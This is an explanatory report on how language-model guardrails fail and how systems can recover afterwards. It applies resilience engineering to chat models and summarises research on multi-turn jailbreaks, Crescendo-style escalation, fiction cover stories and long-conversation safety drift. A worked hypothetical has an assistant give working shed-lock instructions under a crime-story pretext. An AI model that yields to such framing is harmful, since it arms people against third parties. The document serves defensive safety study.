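# Designing language model safety for recovery after a guardrail has failed

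## What does it mean for a guardrail to fail, and for a system to recover?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by continuing the text it receives. A model that can explain a chemistry lesson may also be able to explain how to make a poison, so developers add guardrails, which are safeguards meant to keep the model from giving unsafe output. Most work on guardrails aims to stop unsafe content before the model produces it. Recovery means detecting that a guardrail has failed and returning the system to safe behaviour with as little harm as possible. The model itself may do this, or a separate program that checks its output, or the staff of the company that runs it.

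### How a chat model writes

The model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. To write each token, the model reads its context: the user's message, the earlier messages, its own earlier answers, and any added files, search results or developer instructions. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end of the context and repeats the process. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes each token t_i as depending on the prompt P and all the earlier tokens in the answer, t_1 to t_(i−1).

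An unfinished answer is therefore part of the input for its own continuation, so an unsafe opening makes more unsafe text likely. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trace real attacks on safety-trained models to this tendency and point out that an ordinary model cannot take back a token. The same thing happens across a conversation. A turn is one user message and the model's answer to it, and an unsafe answer at one turn is part of the context at the next.

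Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages, in which the model first produces a reasoning trace from the request and then produces the answer from both the request and the trace. The user normally sees the answer and at most a summary of the trace.

### The safeguards in and around the model

Refusal training changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples until it tends to answer harmful requests with a refusal or some other safe reply. This makes unsafe answers less likely but doesn't eliminate them. The training also has to generalize to cases that no example covered. Zhang, Chi and colleagues observe that the safety examples are relatively few and mostly in English, while the range of possible user inputs is practically infinite. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model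 to produce output its safeguards should have blocked, and a multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attempt over several messages.

The other safeguards are mostly classifiers, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes as smaller, automated AI systems that detect dangerous requests or harmful outputs. An input filter reads the user's message before the model answers. An output monitor reads the answer, often while the model is still writing it. Each can miss harm that depends on text it doesn't read. For instance, attackers have got models to answer in innocent-sounding code words, so that the answer looks harmless unless it is read with the request. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the company responded with a classifier that reads the request and answer together. A conversation-level classifier judges the conversation so far. *Constitutional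 Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on Anthropic's system, also describes evaluating answers in their full conversational context.

Companies use these layers together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists layers ranging from refusals trained into the model, through system-level classifiers, to offline threat detection and disruption, which can continue after the user has left.

### Failure, refusal and recovery

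A guardrail failure is the point at which unsafe content starts to appear despite a guardrail meant to prevent it. A failure can therefore happen in text that no user ever reads. The point is hard to locate in a reasoning trace, because a dangerous method may appear there only to be rejected. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore call a reasoning state unsafe if continuing from it would probably lead to an unsafe result.

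*Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso et al., 2026) defines recovery as the first safe answer after an unsafe one. It calls the recovery absolute if the model then stays safe to the end of the conversation, and temporary if it fails again. The paper studies models that return to safety unaided. A designer will also want to count recoveries that rely on outside help, such as a monitor that cuts an answer short, and to know how much unsafe content reached the user first. Labeling each answer safe or unsafe does not record that amount.

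If the model declines a request at the outset, no unsafe text exists and there is nothing to recover from. Product terms blur the difference between this kind of refusal and an answer stopped midway. When a classifier halts a Claude answer midway, the developer's software receives the stop reason "refusal", even though some text may already have gone out, as the sample response in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows. The model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. Stopping is also not always enough for recovery. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that a guardrail that only blocks offers no way out of a situation that is already dangerous. In their example, an AI agent driving a car can cause an accident by refusing to steer as an obstacle approaches at speed.

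Recovery is also different from repairing a damaged model. Further training on harmful examples can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, and a developer can try to restore its refusals by retraining it. Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and benefits later conversations. Recovery happens within the conversation or task that went wrong, or in its aftermath. Developers may train a model in advance to recover better, but its weights stay fixed while it corrects itself.

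### A failure at turn 3

Suppose a user asks a general-purpose assistant about locks. At turn 1 he asks how a padlock works, and at turn 2 he asks why cheap ones are weaker. The model gives harmless answers to both. At turn 3 he says he is writing a crime story in which a burglar has to open the padlock on a shed. The shed is his real neighbour's, and he names the padlock's make. In its hidden reasoning, the model accepts that the request is for a story, and it then writes five steps for opening the padlock. The first two steps repeat general facts, but the instructions from step three on would work on the real shed.

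At turn 4 the user asks for a simpler version of step four and gets it. At turn 5 he asks on which evenings the neighbour is likely to be out. The model declines and adds that it should not have given the instructions. At turn 6 he asks for everything so far on a single page, and the model declines again. By the test in *Learning from Mistakes*, the model recovered absolutely at turn 5, even though the user has had working instructions since turn 3.

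Recovery could have started at four moments, and the safeguards have different material to work with at each.

| Moment | Input filter | The model | Output monitor | Conversation-level classifier | What the user holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning, turn 3 | Has let the request through as fiction | Can reconsider and change course | Has nothing to read, unless it has access to the trace | Can connect the story with a real neighbour's lock | General facts about locks |
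| Visible answer, at step three | Has no further part in this turn | Can break off and decline | Can stop the answer | Can judge the steps against the request and stop the answer | Steps one and two, and part of step three if text goes out unchecked |
| Between turns 3 and 4 | Reads only a request to simplify a step | Can decline and correct itself | Can check the next answer | Can connect the new request with the five steps and block it | All five steps |
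| After turn 6 | Has nothing to act on | Is no longer writing | Can pass its alerts to reviewers | Can reread the whole record and flag it | All five steps, and an easier step four |

When a model corrects itself in its hidden reasoning, the unsafe content doesn't reach the user, but the model must first detect that a piece of fiction has turned into a plan for a particular shed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues train models to make this kind of correction because reasoning models can often catch their own mistakes in other domains but frequently fail to catch unsafe reasoning under attack.

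When a monitor judges only complete answers, Li and colleagues explain, showing the text immediately lets the user read any harmful part before the system can withdraw it, while waiting for the verdict delays the answer for every user. Checking the text as it emerges reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service, describes two settings. By default, the service holds back each chunk of text until it has scanned it. The alternative sends each chunk immediately and scans it in the background, so inappropriate text may reach the user before the scan finishes. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's internal activity. When the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate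 check decides whether to block it or let it continue.

Li and colleagues compiled 12,677 harmful answers to harmful prompts and used a language model to label the sentences. The model marked 46% of the sentences as harmful, and the harmful words were spread fairly evenly through the answers, so stopping halfway would hold back about half of them. But the harm prevented may not be proportional to the number of words withheld. Stopping at step four would prevent nearly all the harm if the burglar can't do without step five, but very little if the crucial information is in step three.

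The five steps stay in the context between turns. They make turn 4 dangerous, even though its request for a simpler step four is unobjectionable in itself. Leftover text also causes trouble after a successful stop. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the classifier, or to clear the history, because the conversation will otherwise keep being refused. In the company's own apps, many requests that its Fable models are not allowed to answer go to a less capable model. This is a fallback, which is what the system does instead of its normal behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a user who switches back may meet the same block again while the original request remains in the conversation.

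The refusal at turn 5 withholds advice on the neighbour's evenings but does nothing about turn 3. *TAF-MED* (2026) examines similar cases in three-turn conversations with users who declare that they mean to treat themselves medically. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe answer at the second turn, 495 were safe again at the third. The study still counts all 495 as failures, because the user already had guidance to act on.

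After turn 6, the company has only the record to work from. OpenAI says it may send accounts that cross its risk thresholds in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to deeper automated review, and sometimes to human reviewers. It says it may also tighten the blocking on an account, suspend it or ban it. These measures would protect the neighbour more from the next conversation than from this one. Actions can be easier to reverse than disclosures. If the assistant had been an agent, a model that also operates software tools, and had ordered equipment for the burglary, someone might still be able to cancel the order. OpenAI monitors its agents with a system that can pause or end a conversation, but it warns that harmful actions can occur before the system intervenes.

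### Why failures will still occur

This would matter little if guardrails hardly ever failed, and the best ones are now very good. Anthropic reports that its testers made 198,000 attempts against its newer classifiers and found one high-risk vulnerability. But companies concentrate defences this strong on a few grave dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons. The defences in the padlock conversation would probably be weaker.

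Weaker guardrails let many harmful requests through. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), an input classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful test requests as safe, and the final design also checks the model's answer. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that models that had at first refused harmful requests became substantially more likely to comply when a hostile user kept going, and that every model tested followed this pattern. Anthropic writes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. OpenAI thinks it likely that any model built on deep learning has some universal jailbreaks, which work across many different forbidden requests.

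Some guardrails will fail. How much safety can a system still provide afterwards? Resilience engineering, the study of how systems cope when events exceed their defences, addresses this question for systems in general. For language models, the answer has to include the drawbacks of recovery measures. A detector that fires early enough to keep step three from the user will also interrupt some novelists who intend no harm, and the effort spent building it could have gone into making the failure at turn 3 rarer.

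## What does resilience engineering say about designing for failure?

Resilience engineering emerged in the 2000s as a branch of safety research focused on aviation, medicine and other work in which people keep complicated systems running. Its researchers assume that every system will eventually meet a situation its designers did not foresee. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from two of its founders, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods. They developed their concepts for cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, so designers need to adapt and test them before applying them to a chat model.

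### Counting what goes right

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), a white paper from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, compares Hollnagel's two ideas of safety. Under Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. Managers look for failures, trace their causes, and then remove the causes or add barriers. Under Safety-II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right, and managers also study ordinary, successful work.

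The case for Safety-II starts with how rare accidents are. Airlines made 37.5 million flights in 2012 and had 75 accidents, so an investigator who reads only accident reports learns nothing about nearly all flights. EUROCONTROL's white paper credits the good record to pilots, controllers and engineers who constantly adjust their work to the conditions. The same adjustments sometimes combine badly and cause an accident, but a manager who prevented them would lose the successes too. The paper presents Safety-II as a complement to the traditional focus on failures and expects many existing practices to continue. Safety-II has critics within safety engineering, including Leveson (2020), whose *Safety III* proposes an alternative based on systems theory and on controlling the properties that emerge when a system's parts interact.

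Refusal training and input filters belong to Safety-I. Safety-II also requires developers to study harmless conversations as closely as attacks and to count a needless refusal as a failure. For example, most people who ask about padlocks for a crime story are presumably writing one, so refusing them would usually be needless. EUROCONTROL's *The Systemic Potentials Management* describes a similar tradeoff in aviation. Doubling or tripling the distance between aircraft would make collisions less likely, but it would reduce the productivity of airlines and air traffic control unacceptably.

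One argument for Safety-II doesn't carry over to language models. Hollnagel (2010) argues in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* that because nothing can succeed and fail at the same time, more successes must mean fewer failures. That holds only if the total stays the same, and a chat service that grows tenfold can give more good answers and more harmful ones. The argument also depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as success, but the burglar at turn 3 would count the clear, accurate answer he got as a success. Counting successes and failures also ignores severity, since one answer that helps someone build a biological weapon would outweigh any number of helpful answers.

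### The four potentials as design requirements

Hollnagel defines resilience as a system's ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance, so that it can keep doing what it has to do under expected and unexpected conditions. He divides it into four abilities, which he later called potentials: responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating.

To respond, an organisation has to notice that something has happened, judge that it matters, know what to do and when, and have the means to do it before it is too late. A chat system therefore needs a prepared action for every type of alarm, and the action must take effect while it can still make a difference. An alarm at step three of the padlock answer that only adds a line to a log is not enough. The system also needs more than one kind of action, because a system that can only block responds in the same way to the burglar, the novelist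 and the driver whose car is heading for an obstacle. EUROCONTROL invokes the law of requisite variety from control theory, under which a controller needs enough different responses to match the different things that can happen.

Monitoring, in Hollnagel's sense, depends on leading indicators, which reliably signal events that are about to happen, whereas lagging indicators are available only afterwards. A chat system therefore needs a signal that arrives before the answer is complete. If a classifier scores finished answers, its score for turn 3 is a lagging indicator for that turn but a leading one for turn 4. Hollnagel warns that people who don't understand how their organisation works tend to pick indicators by spurious correlation. The word "burglar", for example, appears in crime fiction as well as in advice on burglary, so developers should check every signal against harmless conversations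 that resemble the harmful ones.

Learning has to change behaviour, and Hollnagel does not count compiling large accident statistics as learning. He says that an organisation needs frequent opportunities to learn, events that resemble one another, and a way to confirm that it has learned something. After a confirmed guardrail failure, the developer should therefore change the model, a classifier or a procedure, and later test the new version on that failure and on variations of it. A test on the original wording alone might show only that the system had memorised it.

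Anticipation concerns developments beyond current operations, such as new technology or new customer demands. EUROCONTROL calls it the most important potential and the hardest to develop, because it often deals with events that have never happened. Suppose the company behind the padlock assistant plans to let it place orders. The company should first work out how a guardrail could fail once the model can buy things, and make sure that someone can still cancel a purchase.

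How much each of the four abilities matters depends on the work. EUROCONTROL says responding and monitoring may matter most for a controller guiding aircraft, while long-term planning relies on learning and anticipation. Similarly, in a chat service, software has to monitor and respond within seconds. Learning and anticipation fall mainly to the company's staff over weeks or months, because the model's weights don't change during a conversation.

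### Brittleness and saturation

*Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (Woods, 2015) sorts uses of the word "resilience" into four senses. Each sense leads to a different requirement for a chat system.

| Sense of resilience | Meaning | Requirement for a chat system |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returning to normal after a shock | After an unsafe answer, later answers are safe again, although the unsafe text is still in the context |
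| Robustness | Withstanding a wider range of disturbances | Guardrails hold against known attacks and variations on them |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretching to cope when a surprise exceeds the system's normal limits | In a case nobody planned for, the system has options between answering in full and shutting down |
| Sustained adaptability | Keeping the ability to adapt as conditions change over the long run | The company can keep replacing models, classifiers and rules as users and attacks change |

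Woods's own work concentrates on graceful extensibility, which he contrasts with brittleness. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* describes brittleness as a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system past what it can handle. One of his examples is the emergency room, which researchers have studied under changing patient loads, including after a mass-casualty event. On an ordinary evening, the staff can absorb a few extra patients. If dozens arrived at once, a brittle department would keep to its routine until it ran out of beds or staff, and care would then break down for everyone. A department with graceful extensibility would change its priorities and bring in people and rooms from elsewhere in the hospital before it reached that point.

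Saturation is the point at which the beds and staff run out. Woods defines it as the state in which current demands have used up a system's capacity to respond. The risk depends on how much capacity remains compared with the demands still to come. In the padlock conversation, this capacity shrinks as the system sends its text. Before step three the system can still withhold everything that matters, but after turn 3 it can only avoid making things worse.

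Reviewers can become saturated too. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, nearly all harmless, and its detector wrongly flags one in a thousand of the harmless ones. That produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. If the reviewers can read only 800 conversations a day, they fall behind even when there are no attacks. A designer has to set the detector's threshold with the reviewers' capacity in mind, and decide in advance which alarms reviewers will read first when the queue is full.

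Brittleness also affects how developers should test. Two models might each give an unsafe answer in 5% of hostile test conversations. The first gives a vague hint and then refuses all further requests, while the second goes on to answer whatever the user asks. Their attack success rates are identical, but the second model is far more brittle. To find the difference, testers have to continue the conversation past the first failure and record how quickly the model's answers get worse. Even a good result would apply only to the conditions tested. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, objects to treating resilience as a state that a system has reached, since the term refers to what the system will be able to do when conditions change.

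Woods lists three patterns by which adaptive systems break down, and each has a plausible counterpart in a chat service. The first is decompensation, in which problems multiply and responses come too slowly to keep up, as with the reviewers' queue. The second is working at cross-purposes, in which each part does its own job but undermines the whole. For example, a monitor might stop the padlock answer at step three without notifying the model, which then completes the list at the next turn. Guardrails should therefore share what they detect. The third is getting stuck in outdated approaches. Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, before which people under production pressure discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits. A company needs a way to withdraw or replace a safeguard when incident reports contradict the test results on which it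 was approved.

### Where the analogy breaks down

These concepts rest mostly on case studies of skilled people coping with accidents, breakdowns and overload, although Woods also draws on a study of surprise on the battlefield, where there is an opponent. Unlike an accident or breakdown, an attacker on a chat system can try again with small changes until something works. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

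The Safety-II view that variability is valuable is weaker for language models, because an attacker can search for a model's worst behaviour, while ordinary users get something close to its average. The same flexibility that lets a model help a novelist with an odd plot also lets it accept a burglar's cover story. EUROCONTROL praises variability in people and says that engineers design technological systems to have little or none. A language model is a technological system with a great deal of variability, so neither part of that account fits it well.

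Attackers also undermine monitoring and learning. A leading indicator is useful only while it keeps preceding the event, and an attacker who works out which signs trigger a monitor can avoid them. Hollnagel's requirement for learning, that events resemble one another, is harder to meet when an attacker deliberately makes the next event different. Developers can respond by giving testers full knowledge of the monitor and measuring how accurate it remains against their attacks.

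Resilience engineers rely on an operator, such as a pilot or nurse, to notice that something is off and improvise. In most chats the only person present is the user, who may be the attacker, and a reviewer usually arrives after the answer has gone out. A prepared fallback can't fully replace the operator because its designers had to foresee the kind of trouble it handles, which makes it closer to what Woods defines as robustness than to graceful extensibility. A model that noticed a problem nobody had planned for and changed course would come closer to filling the operator's role. Experiments on self-correction could test whether training can reliably produce this behavior.

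Rebound is the concept weakened most by the fact that a company can't recall information its model has given out. An aircraft that returns to its assigned altitude has usually recovered in every sense that matters to its passengers. For a chat system, rebound describes the model's later behaviour but is a poor guide to the harm, as turn 5 of the padlock conversation showed.

The resilience engineering ideas of early signals, timely responses, brittleness and saturation apply best to a chat service, because they depend on limits of time and capacity that constrain the service whether a problem comes from an accident or an attacker. Learning and anticipation remain the company's duties, although an attacker makes both harder. Safety-II is still a reason to measure needless refusals. Graceful extensibility is still a sensible aim, but it is unclear what would provide it in a chat with no operator.

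A good recovery system could also make a developer careless. IRGC (2018), a risk governance research centre, warns that resilience may not discourage inappropriate risk-seeking. A developer confident of catching failures might release a model with weaker refusals than it would otherwise accept. If the harm is irreversible, that would be a bad trade unless the recovery works before the content gets out.

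### Resilience in AI safety

Several researchers have applied similar ideas to AI safety, though not always drawing on Hollnagel and Woods. *R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on ecology and the immune system. It argues that AI should have both resistance, the capacity to withstand known threats, and resilience, the capacity to recover, adapt and improve after unforeseen ones. Its design pairs a fast safety model, which screens inputs and outputs, with a slower, more capable model that reasons about difficult cases and writes the answers. A simulated attacker keeps testing the pair, a verifier judges the results, and both models learn from the failures. The paper's distinction between resistance and resilience does not exactly match the one between prevention and recovery. It counts monitoring and interrupting a model's outputs as resistance, but stopping an unsafe answer midway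 is already a form of recovery.

Sun and colleagues' own recovery procedure, "reset-and-recover", works on a larger scale. When the system crosses a serious danger line, its development halts. Trusted earlier versions of its components then help diagnose the failure and rebuild a version that passes verification. This could protect later users, but it wouldn't take back the answer that revealed the problem. They acknowledge that the comparison with biology is limited here, because living systems can tolerate individual failures, while advanced AI may cause irreversible ones.

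The paper also gives a short proof that safety can last. Let A_t be the system at development step t, and let M be the set of systems that count as safe. Assume that some initial system is in M, and that whenever A_t is in M, the updating process produces an A_(t+1) that is also in M. By induction, every later system is in M. The proof is valid, but nearly all the difficulty of AI safety lies in making the second assumption true. If it always held, the reset procedure would never be needed. The paper reports no experiment testing whether its proposed design works.

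Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, want AI systems to improve after failures as well as recover from them. They call such systems "antifragile", Nassim Taleb's term for things that improve under stress, and reserve "resilience" for returning to an earlier state, which Woods calls "rebound". They want developers to keep stress-testing AI systems after release, in simulations or other settings where a failure is recoverable, and to use each failure to widen the range of conditions the system can handle safely. The first strategies they list are mechanisms inside the model, including backtracking, in which a model abandons a faulty passage and tries again.

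Their measure of progress starts from a gap, Δ(t). This is the real-world value of the best possible policy minus the real-world value of the policy that looks best to developers at time t, given their imperfect picture of the world. In simplified form, they average the gap over time:

R(T) = (1/T) × [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T)]

A system is antifragile if R, the average gap so far, falls over time, and fragile if it rises. Gaps of 10, 6 and 5 give averages of 10, 8 and 7, so the system counts as antifragile. If the gap then widens to 6, the system is getting worse, but the average still falls, to 6.75. A company using this measure would therefore need to watch the latest gap as well.

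Jin and Lee also argue that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex systems. They cite a theorem showing that, in any environment with at least three possible states and two steps, one can construct mistaken beliefs under which the policy that looks best is disastrous in reality. The theorem proves that such mistakes are possible, but not how often real developers make them. The paper's evidence consists of theorems and examples from other fields, with no experiment on a chat model. Jin and Lee note that new jailbreaks often appear within days of a guardrail update and that adversaries can adapt faster than developers revise their understanding of the threats. They describe designing systems that steadily shrink this gap as an open problem.

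Woods himself applies the field's ideas to AI. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, a slide talk, addresses software agents that share work with people and with other software. He makes five proposals:

- study how automation helped or hindered during past incidents;
- manage which agents are doing what as the situation changes;
- show people what the agents are about to do next;
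- have agents adapt before they reach saturation;
- test how well people and agents coordinate when something disrupts their work.

The proposal to show an agent's next steps most directly addresses the lack of a human operator, because a person can stop a harmful action only if they see it coming in time. It works better for an agent about to place an order than for a chat answer that takes a few seconds.

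Woods offers more empirical evidence than the two position papers, but it comes from outside chatbots. He relies mainly on a 2025 study by Rayo and colleagues, who re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. They found that automatic safeguards against failure can themselves fail and make the crew's job harder. A missed alarm can delay or mislead the diagnosis, and a false one can prompt the wrong action. They also found that hidden connections between automated systems can make supposedly independent backups fail together.

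These eighteen cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often such safeguards help. Proponents of Safety-II make the same criticism of accident research. The cases do show that a backup can worsen the problem it was meant to contain. A chat service that backs up a trained refusal with a filter, and the filter with a monitor, should therefore measure how often all three miss the same attack. Multiplying their separate failure rates would give that figure only if the failures were independent.

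## How do safeguards fail over several turns?

The time a safeguard has to act depends on how the conversation goes wrong. An attacker may escalate gradually, starting with harmless requests and building on the answers until the model gives one it would have refused at the start. The model may give an unsafe answer in the first or second turn. Or its behaviour may drift over a long conversation without any attack.

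The padlock conversation is a short escalation, because two harmless questions about locks come before the crime story. It would have been an early break if the user had opened with the story and received the five steps immediately. Drift could happen to a real novelist who works on a burglary plot with the assistant for weeks, keeps asking for more realism, and ends up with the same working instructions without intending to break into a shed.

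In the escalation, a detector can compare the request at turn 3 with two earlier turns. In the early break, it has only one message to check, and the model is already answering. The novelist's conversation would give a detector weeks to find a problem, but might never contain a message that looks like an attack.

### Gradual escalation

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) described the best-known escalation attack, Crescendo, which asks harmless-looking questions and refers back to the model's own answers to lead it towards forbidden content. Later that year, Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI found that people writing multi-turn jailbreaks by hand could defeat circuit breakers, a defence that had worked very well against single-message attacks. Circuit breakers use extra training to change how a model internally processes harmful text, so that it can't go on writing it.

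In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) looked inside two models to find out why multi-turn jailbreaks work. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and the same model with circuit breakers added. An automated attacker using Crescendo made 20 attempts on each model for each of ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns per attempt. It succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the one with circuit breakers. The team that developed circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-message attacks that the training had not covered. The Crescendo rates are approximate, because the language model that scored the attempts did not always apply the researchers' definition of success.

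Each layer of a model turns every token into a list of numbers called a representation, which is 4,096 numbers long in these models. The team collected representations from 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful exchanges, each with one message and one answer, and trained a classifier to tell from the numbers whether a token came from a harmless or a harmful exchange. On new examples of the same kind, it was right more than 99% of the time.

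The team then took five successful attacks, which they had carried out by hand, and examined the final unsafe answer in each. Call the user's messages p_1 to p_n and the model's answers r_1 to r_n. The researchers gave the model only the last k turns:

p_(n−k+1), r_(n−k+1), …, p_n, r_n

The model reads the last k turns of the conversation, from just the last request and the unsafe answer r_n (k = 1) to the whole conversation (k = n). The classifier scores only the tokens of r_n, which stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the history before them.

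In both models, the share of tokens the classifier labeled harmful tended to fall as more earlier turns were included. Adding a single earlier turn usually caused a sharp drop, except in a conversation about firearms. With the full history, the unsafe answer was closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones. Replacing the history with a blunt request for the same content raised the harmful share again.

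Two further tests examined which parts of the history mattered. Pasting the whole conversation into one user message gave nearly identical results, so it made almost no difference whether the model could identify the earlier answers as its own. Hiding the earlier answers made the final one look more harmful in some conversations, which suggests that those answers had helped the attack. In others it changed little, and the attack probably depended mostly on the user's messages.

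Bullwinkel and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why safeguards fail over several turns. No single request contains openly harmful wording, so the model's internal representations stay in a region associated with harmless text, and the model complies. By the last turn, the context contains everything the model needs to produce the harmful answer, but the model still represents that answer as benign.

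The evidence for this is suggestive. The researchers acknowledge that their classifier may have picked up a difference other than harmfulness between its training examples and the conversations. A longer input might change the numbers regardless of its content. Five successful attacks on two small models also can't show how larger models, or models that reason before answering, behave.

Even if the explanation is wrong, a detector trained on single exchanges can misread the end of a long conversation. Companies that monitor a model's internal activity, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra, therefore need to train and test their detectors on escalating conversations. The unsafe answers were also easier to recognise with less of the conversation attached, which is a reason to check an answer on its own as well as in context.

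*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* measured how quickly safeguards fail under pressure in three open models. It tested each model on two harmful goals, one involving specialised medical advice and the other weapon construction. A second copy of the model played a hostile user who pursued one goal to the end, and a separate classifier labelled every answer. Across the six pairings of model and goal, the average share of safe answers fell from 96% at the first answer to 49% at the sixth and about 30% at the fifty-first. The decline began around the second answer, and most of it had happened by the sixth.

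Over the long conversations, the classifier generally labeled the hostile user's messages as increasingly safe, while the model's answers became less safe. An input filter that read only the newest message could have become less likely to flag it as the danger increased. The labels may be misleading, however, since an innocent-sounding follow-up can still serve a harmful goal. The percentages also include conversations that had already failed at an earlier turn, so they don't show when the first failure happened. Researchers need to measure separately how the first failure affects later answers.

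### Early breaks

Some safeguards fail without any build-up over earlier turns. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on five harmful goals, holding one conversation per model for each goal. An attacking model had up to ten rounds in each of the 15 conversations. Three judge models scored every answer from 1, an outright refusal, to 5, a complete and directly usable answer. An answer counted as a jailbreak if its median score was at least 4.

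Four conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in round 1. In those three, the attacker presented the request as legitimate academic or technical work, and all three judges gave each answer a 5. The fourth came in round 2, after GPT-5.2 had refused outright and the attacker had changed its cover story.

Fifteen conversations are too few to estimate rates precisely. If they were independent and shared the same underlying jailbreak rate, a 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 8% to 55%. Three of the four jailbreaks happened in round 1, which gives an interval of about 19% to 99% for the share that happen in that round. Claude failed twice and the other two models once each, a difference of one conversation. Owiredu-Ashley warns against treating any of the results as a stable property of a model. He had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford them.

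The results show that leading models of early 2026 could fail completely on the first message. A conversation-level classifier then has no earlier messages to use, and the user has a usable answer by the start of turn 2. A safeguard can therefore prevent the harm only by acting before or during the first answer.

In the 11 conversations that never produced a jailbreak, the models did not become less resistant over time. Their scores varied in the early rounds and then settled at 1 or 2, both of which are refusals. This doesn't necessarily contradict the steep decline in the open models, because the experiments differed. ADVERSA used larger commercial models and stopped each conversation at the first jailbreak, while the other study continued past the first unsafe answer and counted the ones that followed.

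ADVERSA's attacker also struggled to keep up pressure over many turns. It had been trained on single messages, and in 30-turn trial runs it began to drift from its goal after about 15 turns, eventually thanking the other model for its thoughtful insights. Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations and told the attacker not to copy its target's tone. The attacker still refused three times to attack, all in conversations with Gemini, so Gemini may appear more resistant than it was. A more persistent attacker might have succeeded in some of the 11 conversations where the safeguards held.

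### Drift without an attacker

OpenAI gave the clearest acknowledgement of drift in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

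The admission is credible because a company has little reason to invent such a weakness in its own product. But the company gave no figures for how often the safeguards weaken or how long a conversation has to be before they do.

Cheng, Kang and Jiang (2026) argue in *The Slow Drift of Support* that models in long mental-health conversations gradually overstep safety boundaries because they are trying to comfort and empathise with the user. They tested three leading models under two kinds of pressure, a set progression and probing that adapted to the model. They conclude that single-turn tests can't establish how well a model keeps to its boundaries. But the study shows boundaries eroding under pressure from simulated users, whereas most real users in this setting would be seeking help.

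OpenAI has since claimed that an updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, as the technology news site The Decoder reported in October 2025. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further update in May. The company says safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others in tests that simulated long, high-risk conversations.

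OpenAI did not give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. Because a rate can't exceed 100%, a relative increase of 50% means that at most two-thirds of the responses were safe before the update. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, at most half were. Either way, before the update, at least a third of the responses in these tests were not the safe ones OpenAI intended. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so this doesn't contradict the 95% figure, and it isn't an estimate for ordinary conversations.

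The May tests also measured something slightly different from drift, namely whether the model noticed that earlier messages had changed the meaning of a later request. For example, a question about medicine doses means something different when the user spoke of despair an hour earlier. A model can miss that connection even if its safety training is as strong at message 200 as at message 2. To measure drift directly, testers could place the same sensitive message early in some harmless conversations and late in others, and compare the answers. OpenAI's published figures don't include that comparison.

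Safeguards have the most time to respond to drift, but drift may have no obvious point of failure. A model that becomes slightly more indulgent with each answer could do harm before any single answer counts as unsafe. A detector would have to detect a trend across answers. Blocking a message would also be a crude response to someone in distress who has broken no rule.

### Recent tests of commercial models

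The largest recent comparison comes from Cisco, a network equipment company that also sells AI security products. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies. They sent each model 2,006 single messages and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all 15. These are some of the attack success rates they found.

| Model | Single message | Several turns |
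|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

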